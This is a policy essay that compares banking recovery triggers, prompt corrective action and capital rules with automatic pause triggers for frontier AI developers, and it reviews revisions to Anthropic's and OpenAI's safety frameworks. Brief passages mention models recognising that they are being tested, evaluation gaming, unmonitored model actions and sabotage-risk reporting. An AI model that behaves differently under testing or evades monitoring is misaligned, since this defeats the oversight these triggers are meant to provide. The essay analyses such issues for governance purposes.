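Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, a few days before Credit Suisse asked for emergency help. In a letter introducing its review, the Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement". Senior managers had not controlled basic interest rate and liquidity risks, and the board had not held them to account.

The letter points to a highly concentrated business model, interest rate risk and heavy reliance on uninsured deposits. A bank can measure all of these long before a run, and the EBA's optional list includes the concentration of funding sources. But such measures change slowly, and one that has been high for years without harm can start to look normal. The bank also changed the assumptions behind some of its risk measures, which made the risks look smaller.

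The Federal Reserve (2023) concedes that Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew. When they did identify weaknesses, they did too little to make sure that the bank fixed them. At Credit Suisse, by contrast, the supervisor pushed for changes but the bank resisted.

Silicon Valley Bank's failure provides little evidence about formal recovery indicators, because no US recovery planning guidance applied to it. The bank was not among the eight companies covered by the Federal Reserve's letter SR 14-8, and the OCC did not supervise it.

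### The OCC's case for repeal

The OCC, which had reviewed real recovery plans as a supervisor, concluded in 2026 that they were not useful. It mainly argued that a plan is "scenario-dependent or otherwise conjectural", so it will probably be of little use in a different crisis. In the OCC's view, managers know their own bank best and should respond to events as they happen. The OCC also believes that banks watch for signs of stress even when no rule requires it, and that the paperwork draws staff away from financial risks that could seriously damage a bank.

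Recovery plans took an estimated 32,000 hours a year at each of 21 banks, or roughly 672,000 hours in total. But the OCC estimated that repeal would save only about $20 million a year, which is about $30 an hour, or a little under $1 million per bank. That hourly rate is low for the staff who would write such a plan, so either one of the estimates is off or the OCC expects banks to keep doing much of the work. For a bank with at least $100 billion in assets, $1 million a year is a small price if the plan has any real chance of preventing a failure.

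The OCC received eight comments on its proposal to repeal its recovery planning guidelines, and two supported repeal. One of these argued that the guidelines duplicated other contingency planning. Several opponents of repeal saw value in the planning process. One feared that an institution without a plan might panic and make poor decisions that quickly destroyed value. Another said that planning teaches each part of a bank its role before a crisis.

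Two commenters objected that the OCC had offered too little evidence. One asked how repeal would affect supervision and other remaining safeguards, such as resolution planning. The other pointed out that the OCC had given no evidence for its two central claims, that plans help little under stress and that banks notice stress without prescribed triggers. The OCC replied that it relied on supervisory observation and expert judgment, as it had for earlier versions of the guidelines. It published no figures on how many plans it had reviewed or how often a bank had used one.

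Several commenters cited the bank failures of 2023 as a reason to keep the OCC's recovery planning guidelines. The OCC assumed that they meant Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank. The OCC did not supervise any of the three. The Federal Reserve was the primary federal supervisor of Silicon Valley Bank (Federal Reserve, 2023), and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation was the primary federal supervisor of the other two. All three also had less than $250 billion in assets, the minimum for the guidelines at the time, so the guidelines would not have covered them even if they had been national banks. Their failures therefore don't show whether the guidelines work.

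The OCC acknowledges that it learned little from the bank stress of 2023. When it extended its recovery planning guidelines to smaller banks in 2024, it reasoned that banks with more than $100 billion in assets were large and complex enough to benefit. It did not rely on any observation that covered banks had used their plans during the 2023 stress. Thirteen months later, with little change in its published evidence, it proposed repealing the guidelines after what it describes as an effort to reset its tolerance for risk.

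FINMA saw the same weakness in recovery plans as the OCC did, since Credit Suisse's options turned out to be slower and less valuable than planned, but it drew the opposite conclusion. It still thinks that having to write a plan makes managers consider a crisis in depth, and it intends to examine more closely whether banks could carry out their measures in time. FINMA's position is more convincing for indicators, because a bank can notice falling liquidity without having predicted the cause, even if hypothetical scenarios are a poor guide to how a crisis will unfold. The OCC's assumption that large banks will interpret such signs well on their own is doubtful, given that one bank needed weeks to work out the effect of a downgrade.

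### Breaches and recoveries nobody has counted

Judging advisory triggers properly requires knowing how many breaches occurred, how many led to action and how many banks recovered because of that action. The EBA, ECB Banking Supervision and the OCC gave none of these numbers when they explained their conclusions. Outsiders can't work out the numbers because recovery plans are confidential.

Detailed official reviews usually follow failures, so they give a biased sample of how indicators perform. Suppose 50 banks breach a capital indicator. Forty act and recover, eight do nothing and recover anyway, and two do nothing and fail. The public would read two reviews about ignored warnings and nothing about the 40 banks that responded. The public would read the same two reviews if the other 48 banks had all ignored the breach and recovered by luck, although the indicator would be nearly worthless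 in that case and valuable in the first.

The public evidence also predates or falls outside the current EU rules. The 2019 plans came before the EBA introduced its reporting deadlines and told banks to set capital thresholds above the buffers. Credit Suisse was under Swiss supervision, and Silicon Valley Bank had no duty to keep recovery indicators. No one outside the supervisory authorities yet knows whether the EBA's changes have led banks to act sooner.

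European supervisors could use the notifications and explanations that the guidelines have called for since February 2022 to publish yearly totals of breaches for each category of indicator, including how many turned out to be false alarms, without naming any bank. An AI regulator could collect the same kind of records from the first day. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so anonymous totals would hide very little, and the regulator would have to agree with the companies in advance on how much to publish.

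## Whether a breach should compel action

Credit Suisse's managers could not have postponed action under an automatic trigger. Banking already has several automatic triggers, most set at capital levels well below a recovery threshold. Their record gives AI developers some idea of the benefits and drawbacks of copying them.

### Why the EBA leaves the decision open

Under what the EBA calls the "principle of non-automaticity", the bank decides whether to act on a breach, because the breach may not reflect any real deterioration. The bank whose ratio dipped because auditors had not yet verified its profits is an example. If the breach had forced it to sell new shares, its existing shareholders would have given up part of the company to fix a problem that was about to disappear.

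Discretion also makes early thresholds acceptable to banks. The EBA can ask banks to set thresholds above their buffers because a breach obliges them only to consider whether to act. If a breach at 11.0% forced the example bank to raise capital, 11.0% would become its real minimum, and the bank would press for a lower threshold.

### Prompt corrective action in the United States

Prompt corrective action is a US rule that forces supervisors to take harsher steps as a bank's capital falls. Congress adopted it in 1991, after critics blamed regulators for responding too slowly to the savings and loan crisis. The table gives the current thresholds for national banks, taken from *Capital measures and capital categories* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Tier 1 capital is CET1 plus certain other instruments that absorb losses.

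| Category | Total capital ratio | Tier 1 ratio | CET1 ratio | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
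| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | | |

A single shortfall is enough to move a bank down a category. Under the U.S. Code, an undercapitalized bank generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital. It may not grow its assets until the supervisor accepts the plan, and after that it may grow them only while its capital ratio is improving.

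Once a bank is significantly undercapitalized, the supervisor must take at least one measure from a list that includes making the bank sell shares, dismiss its directors or reduce its size. Some measures, such as a forced share sale or merger, apply unless the supervisor determines that they would not help. The bank also needs written approval to pay its senior executives a bonus.

The strictest deadline applies to critically undercapitalized banks. Within 90 days, the supervisor must appoint a receiver, who sells the bank or winds it up, or a conservator, who runs it. To do anything else, the supervisor must document why the alternative would work better and get the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, to agree. That exception lapses after another 90 days unless the supervisor justifies it again.

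A bank must go into receivership if it is still critically undercapitalized, on average, in the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it first reached that level. About a year may pass before this happens. The bank is exempt only if it is solvent, has kept to its plan, has sustainable earnings and is reducing its share of bad loans, and if the heads of both agencies certify that they do not expect it to fail.

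Most of these duties fall on the supervisor rather than the bank, so an AI developer that wanted to copy the rule would first have to find someone outside the company who would be bound by it.

### How the capital triggers performed

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the rule after the financial crisis. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) covers 569 banks that fell into the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, each at a cost to the deposit insurance fund. Another 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period, 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the fund, and only 30 had returned to health. Another 25 banks failed without first falling into any of the three categories.

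The rule did not make failures much cheaper either. The median loss to the fund was 27.7% of assets at banks that had gone through the process and 29.1% at banks that had not. After GAO adjusted for the banks' financial condition, the process seemed to reduce losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but the difference could have been due to chance.

GAO mainly blamed the choice of indicator, because capital falls late and the bank may be beyond rescue by then. Supervisors often knew about the trouble. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for over a year on average, but in many cases supervisors took no enforcement action or waited until the last days before the capital trigger or the failure. The automatic trigger therefore came too late, and officials often did not use the discretion they had before then. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (2011) likewise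 concluded that regulators had applied the rule appropriately but that its reliance on capital limited what it could do.

These results probably understate the rule's value. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to avoid mandatory action. A bank that survived because it raised capital early for this reason would not appear among the 569.

The bank failures of 2023 exposed the same weakness. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had a CET1 ratio of 12% at the end of 2022, and Signature Bank had 10%. Both were far above the 6.5% minimum for a well-capitalized bank, yet the two failures cost the insurance fund an estimated $22.5 billion. GAO asked Congress to consider adding triggers for problems such as interest rate risk, concentrated assets and poor management.

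An AI developer would repeat this mistake if it tied an automatic pause to the number of people a model has harmed.

### Limits on dividends and bonuses

The European Union has its own automatic rule. When a bank starts using up its capital buffer, Article 141 of the Capital Requirements Directive limits what it may pay out in dividends, share buybacks, bonuses and interest on its riskiest bonds. The limit is a share of recent profits, and it tightens with each 25% of the buffer used. The steps below are for a bank with the general CET1 minimum of 4.5% and only the basic 2.5% buffer.

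| CET1 ratio | Share of recent profits the bank may pay out |
|---|---|
| 6.375% to 7% | 60% |
| 5.75% to 6.375% | 40% |
| 5.125% to 5.75% | 20% |
| 4.5% to 5.125% | None |

If the bank has made a profit of €1 billion and its ratio is 6%, it can pay out at most €400 million. It must normally submit a plan for restoring its capital within five working days. The limit applies without anyone having to decide that the bank is in trouble, and managers cannot avoid it by arguing that the breach is harmless.

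The pandemic tested whether banks would use buffers that carried such a penalty. In March 2020 supervisors told banks they could draw on parts of their buffers to keep lending. Instead, average capital ratios in the euro area rose that year. The rise alone is weak evidence that banks were reluctant to use their buffers, because state guarantees held down loan losses and the European Central Bank had asked banks to suspend dividends. But economists at the central bank later used loan records to compare banks, and found that those with little capital above their buffers had cut lending relative to the others. Some of these banks presumably feared the payout limits, or how investors would react if the banks came close to them.

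In the United States, an industry group had made a similar complaint to GAO that prompt corrective action discouraged banks from drawing on their capital when they needed it. An automatic penalty therefore changes behavior well before anyone breaches the threshold. This would be welcome if it led an AI developer to build its safeguards early, but the developer might test less instead.

### Contingent convertible bonds

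A contingent convertible bond makes the action automatic by contract. If the issuing bank's CET1 ratio falls below a stated level, the bond either turns into shares or loses some or all of its value. EU law requires that level to be at least 5.125% for bonds that count as additional Tier 1 capital, and some banks use 7%.

Suppose the example bank, with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, has issued €2 billion of these bonds with a trigger at 5.125%. Losses reduce its CET1 capital from €12 billion to €5 billion, or 5%. The bonds convert into shares, the bank no longer owes the €2 billion, and its ratio returns to 7%. It has raised capital when investors would not willingly have bought its shares.

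In practice the ratio has been too slow here as well. Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, reported a CET1 ratio of about 10% a few months before it ran out of cash in June 2017, and Credit Suisse reported 14.1% at the end of 2022. Neither bank's ratio fell to the contractual trigger, and in both cases the authorities chose to wipe out the bonds as part of a rescue. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that FINMA had no legal basis for ordering the write-off of Credit Suisse's bonds, which had a face value of about CHF 16 billion, and FINMA appealed. If an automatic trigger is set too low to be reached in time, someone still has to make the decision and may have to defend it for years.

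### The argument for binding oneself in advance

Without a binding rule, a developer decides whether to stop when it has the most to lose by stopping. Suppose a developer promises in January to halt training if a model passes a certain test. It gives up nothing by promising. When the model passes the test in September, the run is nine-tenths complete, the company has announced a release date, and a rival is a few weeks behind. The test result is open to dispute. Stopping would hurt the company immediately, while any harm from continuing would come later and fall mostly on other people. Managers who meant their promise may sincerely conclude that this case is different.

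Economists call this problem time inconsistency. It occurs when a plan that looks best beforehand no longer looks best when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened. A binding rule solves the problem by removing the later decision about whether to follow the plan.

Bank supervision before 1991 somewhat supports this argument. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 cases of banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. Supervisors had wide discretion and preferred to work with banks informally. In about half the cases, the banks' capital did not improve or the underlying causes went uncorrected. With hindsight, GAO judged that supervisors could and should have acted more strongly in 37 cases. It also found that banks were more likely to improve when supervisors used the strongest measures available. This does not prove that the stronger measures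 caused the improvement, because supervisors may have been more willing to use them at banks that could still respond. GAO called for a "tripwire system", and Congress enacted prompt corrective action eight months later.

Two decades later, federal regulators told GAO that the rule had helped state officials close failing banks despite heavy pressure to hold off. This may be the best evidence for committing to action in advance. Although the rule saved the insurance fund little, it gave officials something to point to when people asked for more time. A similar rule would help a risk officer at an AI developer in the same way when colleagues asked for one more week.

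### How often the alarm would be wrong

Much depends on how often a breach means real danger. Suppose that a developer's models are dangerous in 2% of quarters. A test catches 80% of the dangerous cases, but also gives an alarm in 10% of the safe quarters. No company will see 10,000 quarters, but the number is convenient for counting:

- The models are dangerous in 200 quarters, and the test catches 160 of them.
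- They are safe in 9,800 quarters, and the test gives a false alarm in 980.
- Of the 1,140 alarms, 160 are real, which is about 14%.

False alarms outnumber real ones by about six to one, even though the test is right 80 or 90% of the time, because safe quarters are so much more common than unsafe ones.

An automatic pause can still be worth its cost. In an earlier example, a ten-day stop to a training run cost $36 million in idle chips. With 1,140 alarms for every 160 real dangers, the developer pays for about 7.1 pauses, or $257 million, for each real danger it stops. Automatic pauses are worth it if stopping a real danger prevents more than $257 million of harm on average. If a pause works only half the time, the harm has to be twice as large. For a model that might help someone cause an epidemic, either threshold is low compared with the possible harm.

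But the alternative to an automatic pause is usually a decision by management, and good managers can avoid many unnecessary pauses. Suppose they investigate each alarm and pause for 120 of the 160 real ones and 200 of the 980 false ones. They avoid 820 pauses and save $29.5 billion, but they miss 40 dangers that the automatic rule would have caught. The automatic rule is better only if each missed danger would cost more than $738 million.

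Now suppose that managers under pressure pause in only 40 of the real cases and 70 of the false ones. The same calculation gives $309 million. A company has more reason to give up discretion over pausing the less it can trust its own judgment in a crisis.

A second indicator changes the result a great deal if it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, meaning that an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely.

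| Rule for an automatic pause | Real dangers caught, out of 200 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator breached | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| Both breached | 128 | 98 | 57% |
| Either breached | 192 | 1,862 | 9% |

The rule with the most reliable alarms also misses the most dangers. Compared with pausing only when both indicators are breached, pausing when either is breached adds 1,828 stops and catches 64 more dangers. The extra stops cost about $1.03 billion for each additional danger caught. The developer should therefore require both breaches if a missed danger would cause between $64 million and $1.03 billion of harm, and pause on either breach if it would cause more. For catastrophic risks, the developer should probably accept a rule whose alarms are false nine times out of ten, provided that each pause stays short.

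Independent indicators are hard to find. Two capability tests may both miss a capability because the model recognizes that it is being tested, and they may both give false alarms because they share a scoring error. If the second indicator repeated half of the first one's false alarms, only about 21% of the joint alarms would be real, compared with 57% if the indicators were independent. A capability test and a record of what the model does in everyday work would probably be more independent than two tests of the same skill.

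The result also depends on the assumption that models are dangerous in 2% of quarters, and nobody knows the true rate. If it were 10%, 47% of the alarms from a single indicator would be real. An automatic pause that is too crude for today's models could therefore be sensible for later ones if they are dangerous more often, even with the same test.

### Gaming and unforeseen cases

Stronger consequences give developers more reason to avoid a breach by any available means. In *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett warn that developers may train their models to pass the tests while the danger remains. They suggest using private test questions, keeping parts of the method secret and involving people at several stages, so that a developer cannot simply adjust the model until it passes. They also worry that a company could have one version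 of a model tested and release another.

Keeping an outside auditor's questions secret makes the trigger harder to game but also harder to trust. A developer that has to stop a costly training run will want to know exactly why, and without seeing the questions it must accept much of the auditor's finding without being able to check it. The auditor could address this by retiring each set of questions after use and then publishing it.

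Any fixed list of triggers can miss unforeseen cases. FDIC officials told GAO that the non-capital factors behind past banking crises might not matter in the next one. Federal Reserve officials argued that more specific criteria could leave examiners too little room to respond to new risks. The regulators' own record weakens this argument, because discretion did not bring a timely response to familiar problems at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank started an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and had not completed it when the bank failed eight months later. At Signature Bank, liquidity concerns had been open since 2018, and the FDIC took enforcement action one day before the bank failed.

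A Bank for International Settlements report that GAO cites offers a sensible compromise, in which rules set a minimum and supervisors can still act when no rule has been broken. An AI developer could likewise set automatic triggers for the dangers it has anticipated and let its risk officer order a pause for any other reason. Automatic pauses also need exceptions, because a pause can itself do harm. If a model is helping to contain a cyberattack when an unrelated indicator is breached, someone must be able to keep that one task running.

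### When rivals keep going

A bank that stops lending loses customers to its competitors, but the public is no worse off as long as the competitors are sound. The objection that competitors will step in is more serious for AI. If one developer pauses because its model is dangerous and a rival then builds a similar model, the first developer loses its lead and the danger remains. The rival may also have weaker safeguards.

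How much a developer loses by pausing depends on how long the pause lasts. If the time horizon of frontier models doubles every four months, rivals' time horizons grow by about 6% during a ten-day pause and by about 68% during a three-month one. A developer can probably manage the ten-day pause without help from anyone else, but it could lose its lead during the three-month one.

Alaga and Schuett answer the objection by proposing that developers pause together. If one developer's model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, that developer would pause, and the others would learn of the failure and pause work on similar models. While the developers analyzed the danger and added protections, they would not release such models or publish related research, and they would restrict access to similar models already in use. They would resume once the models met a safety threshold, which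 might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The proposal has four versions:

- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- They sign a contract with one another, with penalties for breaking it.
- Each of them hires the same outside auditor, which runs the tests, passes on the warning and decides when work can resume.
- A law requires the tests and the pause.

Alaga and Schuett prefer the shared auditor for the near term and want legal requirements eventually. They consider the voluntary version the easiest to arrange but the least useful, because a single company that refuses to take part might cause severe harm.

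Competition law is a serious obstacle to developers pausing together. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act does much the same in the United States. Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers commit to pausing independently, without discussing it, and have an auditor pass warnings between them. They also advise against retaliating against companies that stay out and against explicit limits on price or output from which the participants would profit. The last recommendation is hard to follow, because a joint decision not to release new models is a limit on output, and companies with popular older models could well profit from it. They note that US courts may not accept public safety as a defense, and that they are not antitrust experts themselves. A statute requiring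 the pause would avoid most of this difficulty, which is one attraction of the pacing laws proposed in 2026.

Companies could also misuse a shared pause. A company that has fallen behind might want to trigger one to catch up, and a leader might trigger one dishonestly to hold back its competitors. Open testing and whistleblower protection would make this riskier but not impossible. Developers could also keep improving their methods on small models during the pause, then advance suddenly when it ends. And a company bound by contract can still pay the penalty and carry on, unless the penalty is large relative to its revenue.

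Alaga and Schuett thought fears of Chinese companies catching up during a pause were overblown. They expected pauses to be short, US export controls to restrict access to advanced chips, and fear of the Chinese government to discourage companies there from building frontier language models. The third reason is now much weaker, because Chinese companies have released many capable language models since 2023. The first still holds for a pause of days or weeks, but not for one that lasts until researchers solve a hard safety problem.

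### Short holds and pauses by default

A developer can choose from several designs that fall between a trigger that only starts a discussion and one that stops work for months.

| Design | What happens at a breach | Who has to make a case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory trigger | Work continues while management decides | Management explains any decision not to act | Delay favors continuing |
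| Short automatic hold | Work stops for a fixed time, then management decides | Whoever wants to extend the hold | Ends too soon if the cause is hard to find |
| Graded limits | Restrictions tighten as the reading gets worse | Nobody | Needs a measure that works at several levels |
| Pause by default | Work stops until someone outside the project approves a restart | Whoever wants to resume | Approval can become routine |
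| Full automatic pause | Work stops until a fixed condition is met | Nobody | Costly when the alarm is false |

Stock exchanges use short holds. When the S&P 500 index of US shares falls 7% from the previous day's close, trading normally stops for 15 minutes and then resumes. This happened four times in March 2020. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after investors appeared to rush to sell before trading stopped. Staff at an AI developer might likewise hurry jobs through if they saw an indicator nearing its threshold, so the developer should apply the hold to running jobs as well as new ones.

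A hold makes false alarms much cheaper. In the invented example, a two-day stop costs $7.2 million. If the developer pauses training for two days after each of the 1,140 alarms, and managers extend the 320 stops they think necessary to the full ten days, the total is $17.4 billion, compared with $41.0 billion if every alarm triggers an automatic ten-day pause. The developer also avoids training a possibly dangerous model during the first investigation. But managers still make the final decision under pressure, and two days may not be long enough to discover anything.

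A pause by default deals with the pressure more directly. The 90-day rule in prompt corrective action is a model for this, because any exception expires unless the supervisor justifies it again. A developer could adopt a faster version in which training stops after a breach. The head of research could ask to resume by giving written reasons, and both the risk officer and an outside body would have to agree. Their permission would last 30 days, and after the second renewal the developer would have to show that its safeguards had measurably improved.

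A European bank also has to give reasons when it decides not to act, but it carries on as before while it prepares them. Under a pause by default, the work has already stopped, so any time spent arguing errs on the side of caution.

The FDIC has moved partway toward this design for its own examiners. Since August 2023, they have had to justify in writing any decision not to escalate a repeated or uncorrected serious concern. GAO considered this insufficient because examiners still only had to consider escalating, and the FDIC said it would make escalation the expected course. The Federal Reserve agreed to write clearer criteria of its own but had not put them into effect when GAO checked later in 2024.

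The right design depends on the indicator. An advisory trigger suits an uncertain measure such as research speed-up. A short hold suits a capability test that staff can repeat within a few days. A pause by default is better for failures of monitoring or access control, because the company can't tell what it is missing while the model keeps running. If the invented developer had used a pause by default for its monitoring indicator, the shutdown would have begun at 11 a.m. on Wednesday instead of 4 p.m., and about 12,500 fewer of the model's actions would have gone unmonitored. The head of research could still have proposed turning off only the new servers, but the model would have stayed off unless that proposal was accepted.

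## Preventing thresholds from being loosened

Even a pause by default fails if the developer can raise the threshold shortly before a model reaches it. Recalibration means changing a threshold or how the firm measures the indicator behind it. Some recalibration is necessary, because a threshold that suited a bank or model last year may no longer give a useful warning. But a firm usually most wants to change a threshold when it is about to breach it.

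### The EBA's rule on recalibration

Under paragraphs 29 to 31 of the EBA guidelines, a bank must review the calibration of its thresholds at least once a year, and sooner if its business or finances change. It must promptly notify its supervisor of any change to the thresholds, and explain and justify it. The supervisor should agree to the change when it assesses the bank's recovery plan. The guidelines do not specify whether the old or new threshold applies until then.

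A bank needs its supervisor's agreement to change what counts as a breach, even though it can decide on its own to do nothing about one.

The EBA added a further restriction in 2021, after supervisors had temporarily relaxed some requirements during the pandemic so that banks could keep lending. Such relief should not automatically change a bank's thresholds, though a supervisor may agree to a change in a justified case. The new thresholds should follow the usual rules for setting them, reflect a change in the bank's own business and finances, and not work against the purpose of the relief. Capital thresholds must also stay above the bank's minimum requirement, not counting buffers. The EBA presents these conditions as examples in paragraph 31 but as the only permitted cases in its reply to the consultation, so a bank could argue that other cases also qualify.

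Two respondents to the consultation objected that thresholds should change with the requirements they relate to. The objection has some merit, since a bank may breach an indicator by using capital that its supervisor has told it to use, although a breach does not force the bank to act. The EBA answered that relief applies to all banks regardless of their condition and does not mean that any of them faces less risk. Recovery options may also be harder and slower to carry out in a systemic crisis, which makes an early warning more valuable.

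Another respondent had the opposite worry, that the exceptions would let banks set thresholds close to the minimum in a crisis. The EBA replied that the minimum is a floor for any adjustment and not a suggested level.

Automatic recalibration could warn a bank too late to raise capital in time. In the earlier worked example, the bank's CET1 requirement, including buffers, is 9.5%, its threshold is 11.0%, and raising capital takes four months. Suppose supervisors temporarily lower the requirement to 8.5% and the threshold drops with it to 10.0%. If the bank loses 0.25 percentage points a month, it gets its warning four months later than it would have at 11.0%. If the relief ends just as the ratio reaches 10.0%, the bank is two months away from falling below its restored requirement, but raising capital still takes four months.

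The EBA gives banks more freedom with early-warning levels, letting each bank set its own as long as they remain consistent with the bank's recovery indicators. An AI developer with the same freedom could quietly postpone the point at which it starts building a safeguard.

### Silicon Valley Bank's changed assumption

A bank can also keep the threshold and remove a breach by changing how it calculates the indicator. Silicon Valley Bank did this in April 2022. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, and it had exceeded its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. The bank changed its model to assume that depositors would leave their money there for longer. This lowered the calculated risk, although the bank still held the same bonds and owed the same deposits.

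A hypothetical bank with €100 billion of assets, €90 billion of deposits and €10 billion of equity shows how one assumption can do this. When interest rates rise by one percentage point, an asset loses roughly 1% of its value for each year until the bank gets its money back. If the average is four years, the bank loses about €4 billion. Low-interest deposits offset part of the loss, because the bank avoids borrowing at the higher rate for as long as customers leave their money there.

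| Assumed life of deposits | Loss on assets | Gain on deposits | Net loss | Share of equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | €4.0 billion | €1.8 billion | €2.2 billion | 22% |
| Three years | €4.0 billion | €2.7 billion | €1.3 billion | 13% |

If the bank's limit is 20% of equity, the longer assumption turns a breach into a comfortable pass.

Silicon Valley Bank supported the change with a study of its deposits, but the evidence was weak because many of the deposits were recent and rising rates give customers a reason to move their money sooner. Customers withdrew about $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and California's banking regulator closed the bank the next day, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review. CCUL, a credit union association, reports from the same review that the bank had 31 unaddressed supervisory warnings about its safety and soundness when it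 failed, triple the average for its peers. A bank that has received such warnings can still change its own model.

AI indicators are even easier to change in this way. METR's three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol showed that scoring cheating differently can move a model across a threshold. Any rule on recalibration therefore has to cover the test, the scoring and the software around the model as well as the threshold.

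### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic issued eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026. The table draws on Anthropic's public list of versions (Anthropic, 2023). The last column is a judgment of how each change affected the company's duties.

| Version | Main change | Anthropic's explanation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Six months between evaluations instead of three | The last round had finished three days late, and rushing lowers quality | Looser |
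| 2.1, March 2025 | A new threshold for help to state weapons programs; two thresholds for AI research instead of one | To clarify which capabilities need stronger safeguards | Mostly stricter |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The security standard known as ASL-3 no longer covers sophisticated insiders | A minor revision | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause; one threshold for AI research instead of two | Ambiguous thresholds, slow governments and safeguards no company can build alone | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting |
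| 3.1, April 2026 | The AI research threshold means a doubling in the pace of overall AI progress, not in researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear | A clarification |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | None in the summary | Stricter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | A revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To match the threat more closely | Unclear from the summary |

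Small changes can matter a good deal. Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the same month that it put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect. The company may well have been right that no developer could yet keep out a sophisticated insider, but the change made the standard easier to meet just as the company had to meet it.

Version 3.0 changed much more. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's original commitment that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, notes that earlier versions described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that version 3.0 removes this language. Version 3.1 adds that the company can pause whenever it thinks fit, which was already true.

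Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many readers supposed. According to Williams and Freund, the first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as reckless development by a clearly bad actor that threatened imminent catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception, letting the company lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Both versions began with strong future safeguards that Anthropic could weaken if rivals did not match them. Under version 3.0, it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

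Version 3.0 also replaced a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. The previous policy required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out. Two weeks later, the threshold was changed to a model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic was not hiding the problem, since it had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. But a bank supervisor would have questioned a change made so close to a possible breach.

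Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. Second, governments had been slow to act. Third, some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes its own highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

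Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the policy itself gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, since doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. That is a real defect in a trigger, but having someone else make the declaration could equally fix it.

In return, Anthropic promised to publish risk reports every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets "rather than being hard commitments". It kept its existing safeguards. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company has basically given up on hard commitments and had already changed requirements when they became inconvenient. Williams and Freund also disliked the loss of the pause commitment at first, but came to view the change more favorably because they doubted that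 Anthropic would ever have paused and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting.

### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

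The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed the two lower ratings and set thresholds for what a model can do. OpenAI can release a model with "High" capability once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The old version set a ceiling of medium risk after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a highly capable model if it reduced the remaining risk enough. The change is therefore smaller than Fortune (2025) suggested when it described a move away from that ceiling. But the new version relies more on the company's judgment of what is sufficient, whereas the old one tied the decision to a rating on a published scale.

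The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI's reason is that a rival's release raises the risk in the world and limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can reduce it. This is a better argument for loosening than the banks had, since relief from a supervisor does not change the danger. If anyone can already get instructions for a weapon from one model, blocking them in another achieves less. But the least careful developer could then lower everyone's standards. Each of the others could lower its standards to just above that developer's and find that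 its own adjustment added little risk, even if the adjustments together added a lot. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the conditions hold.

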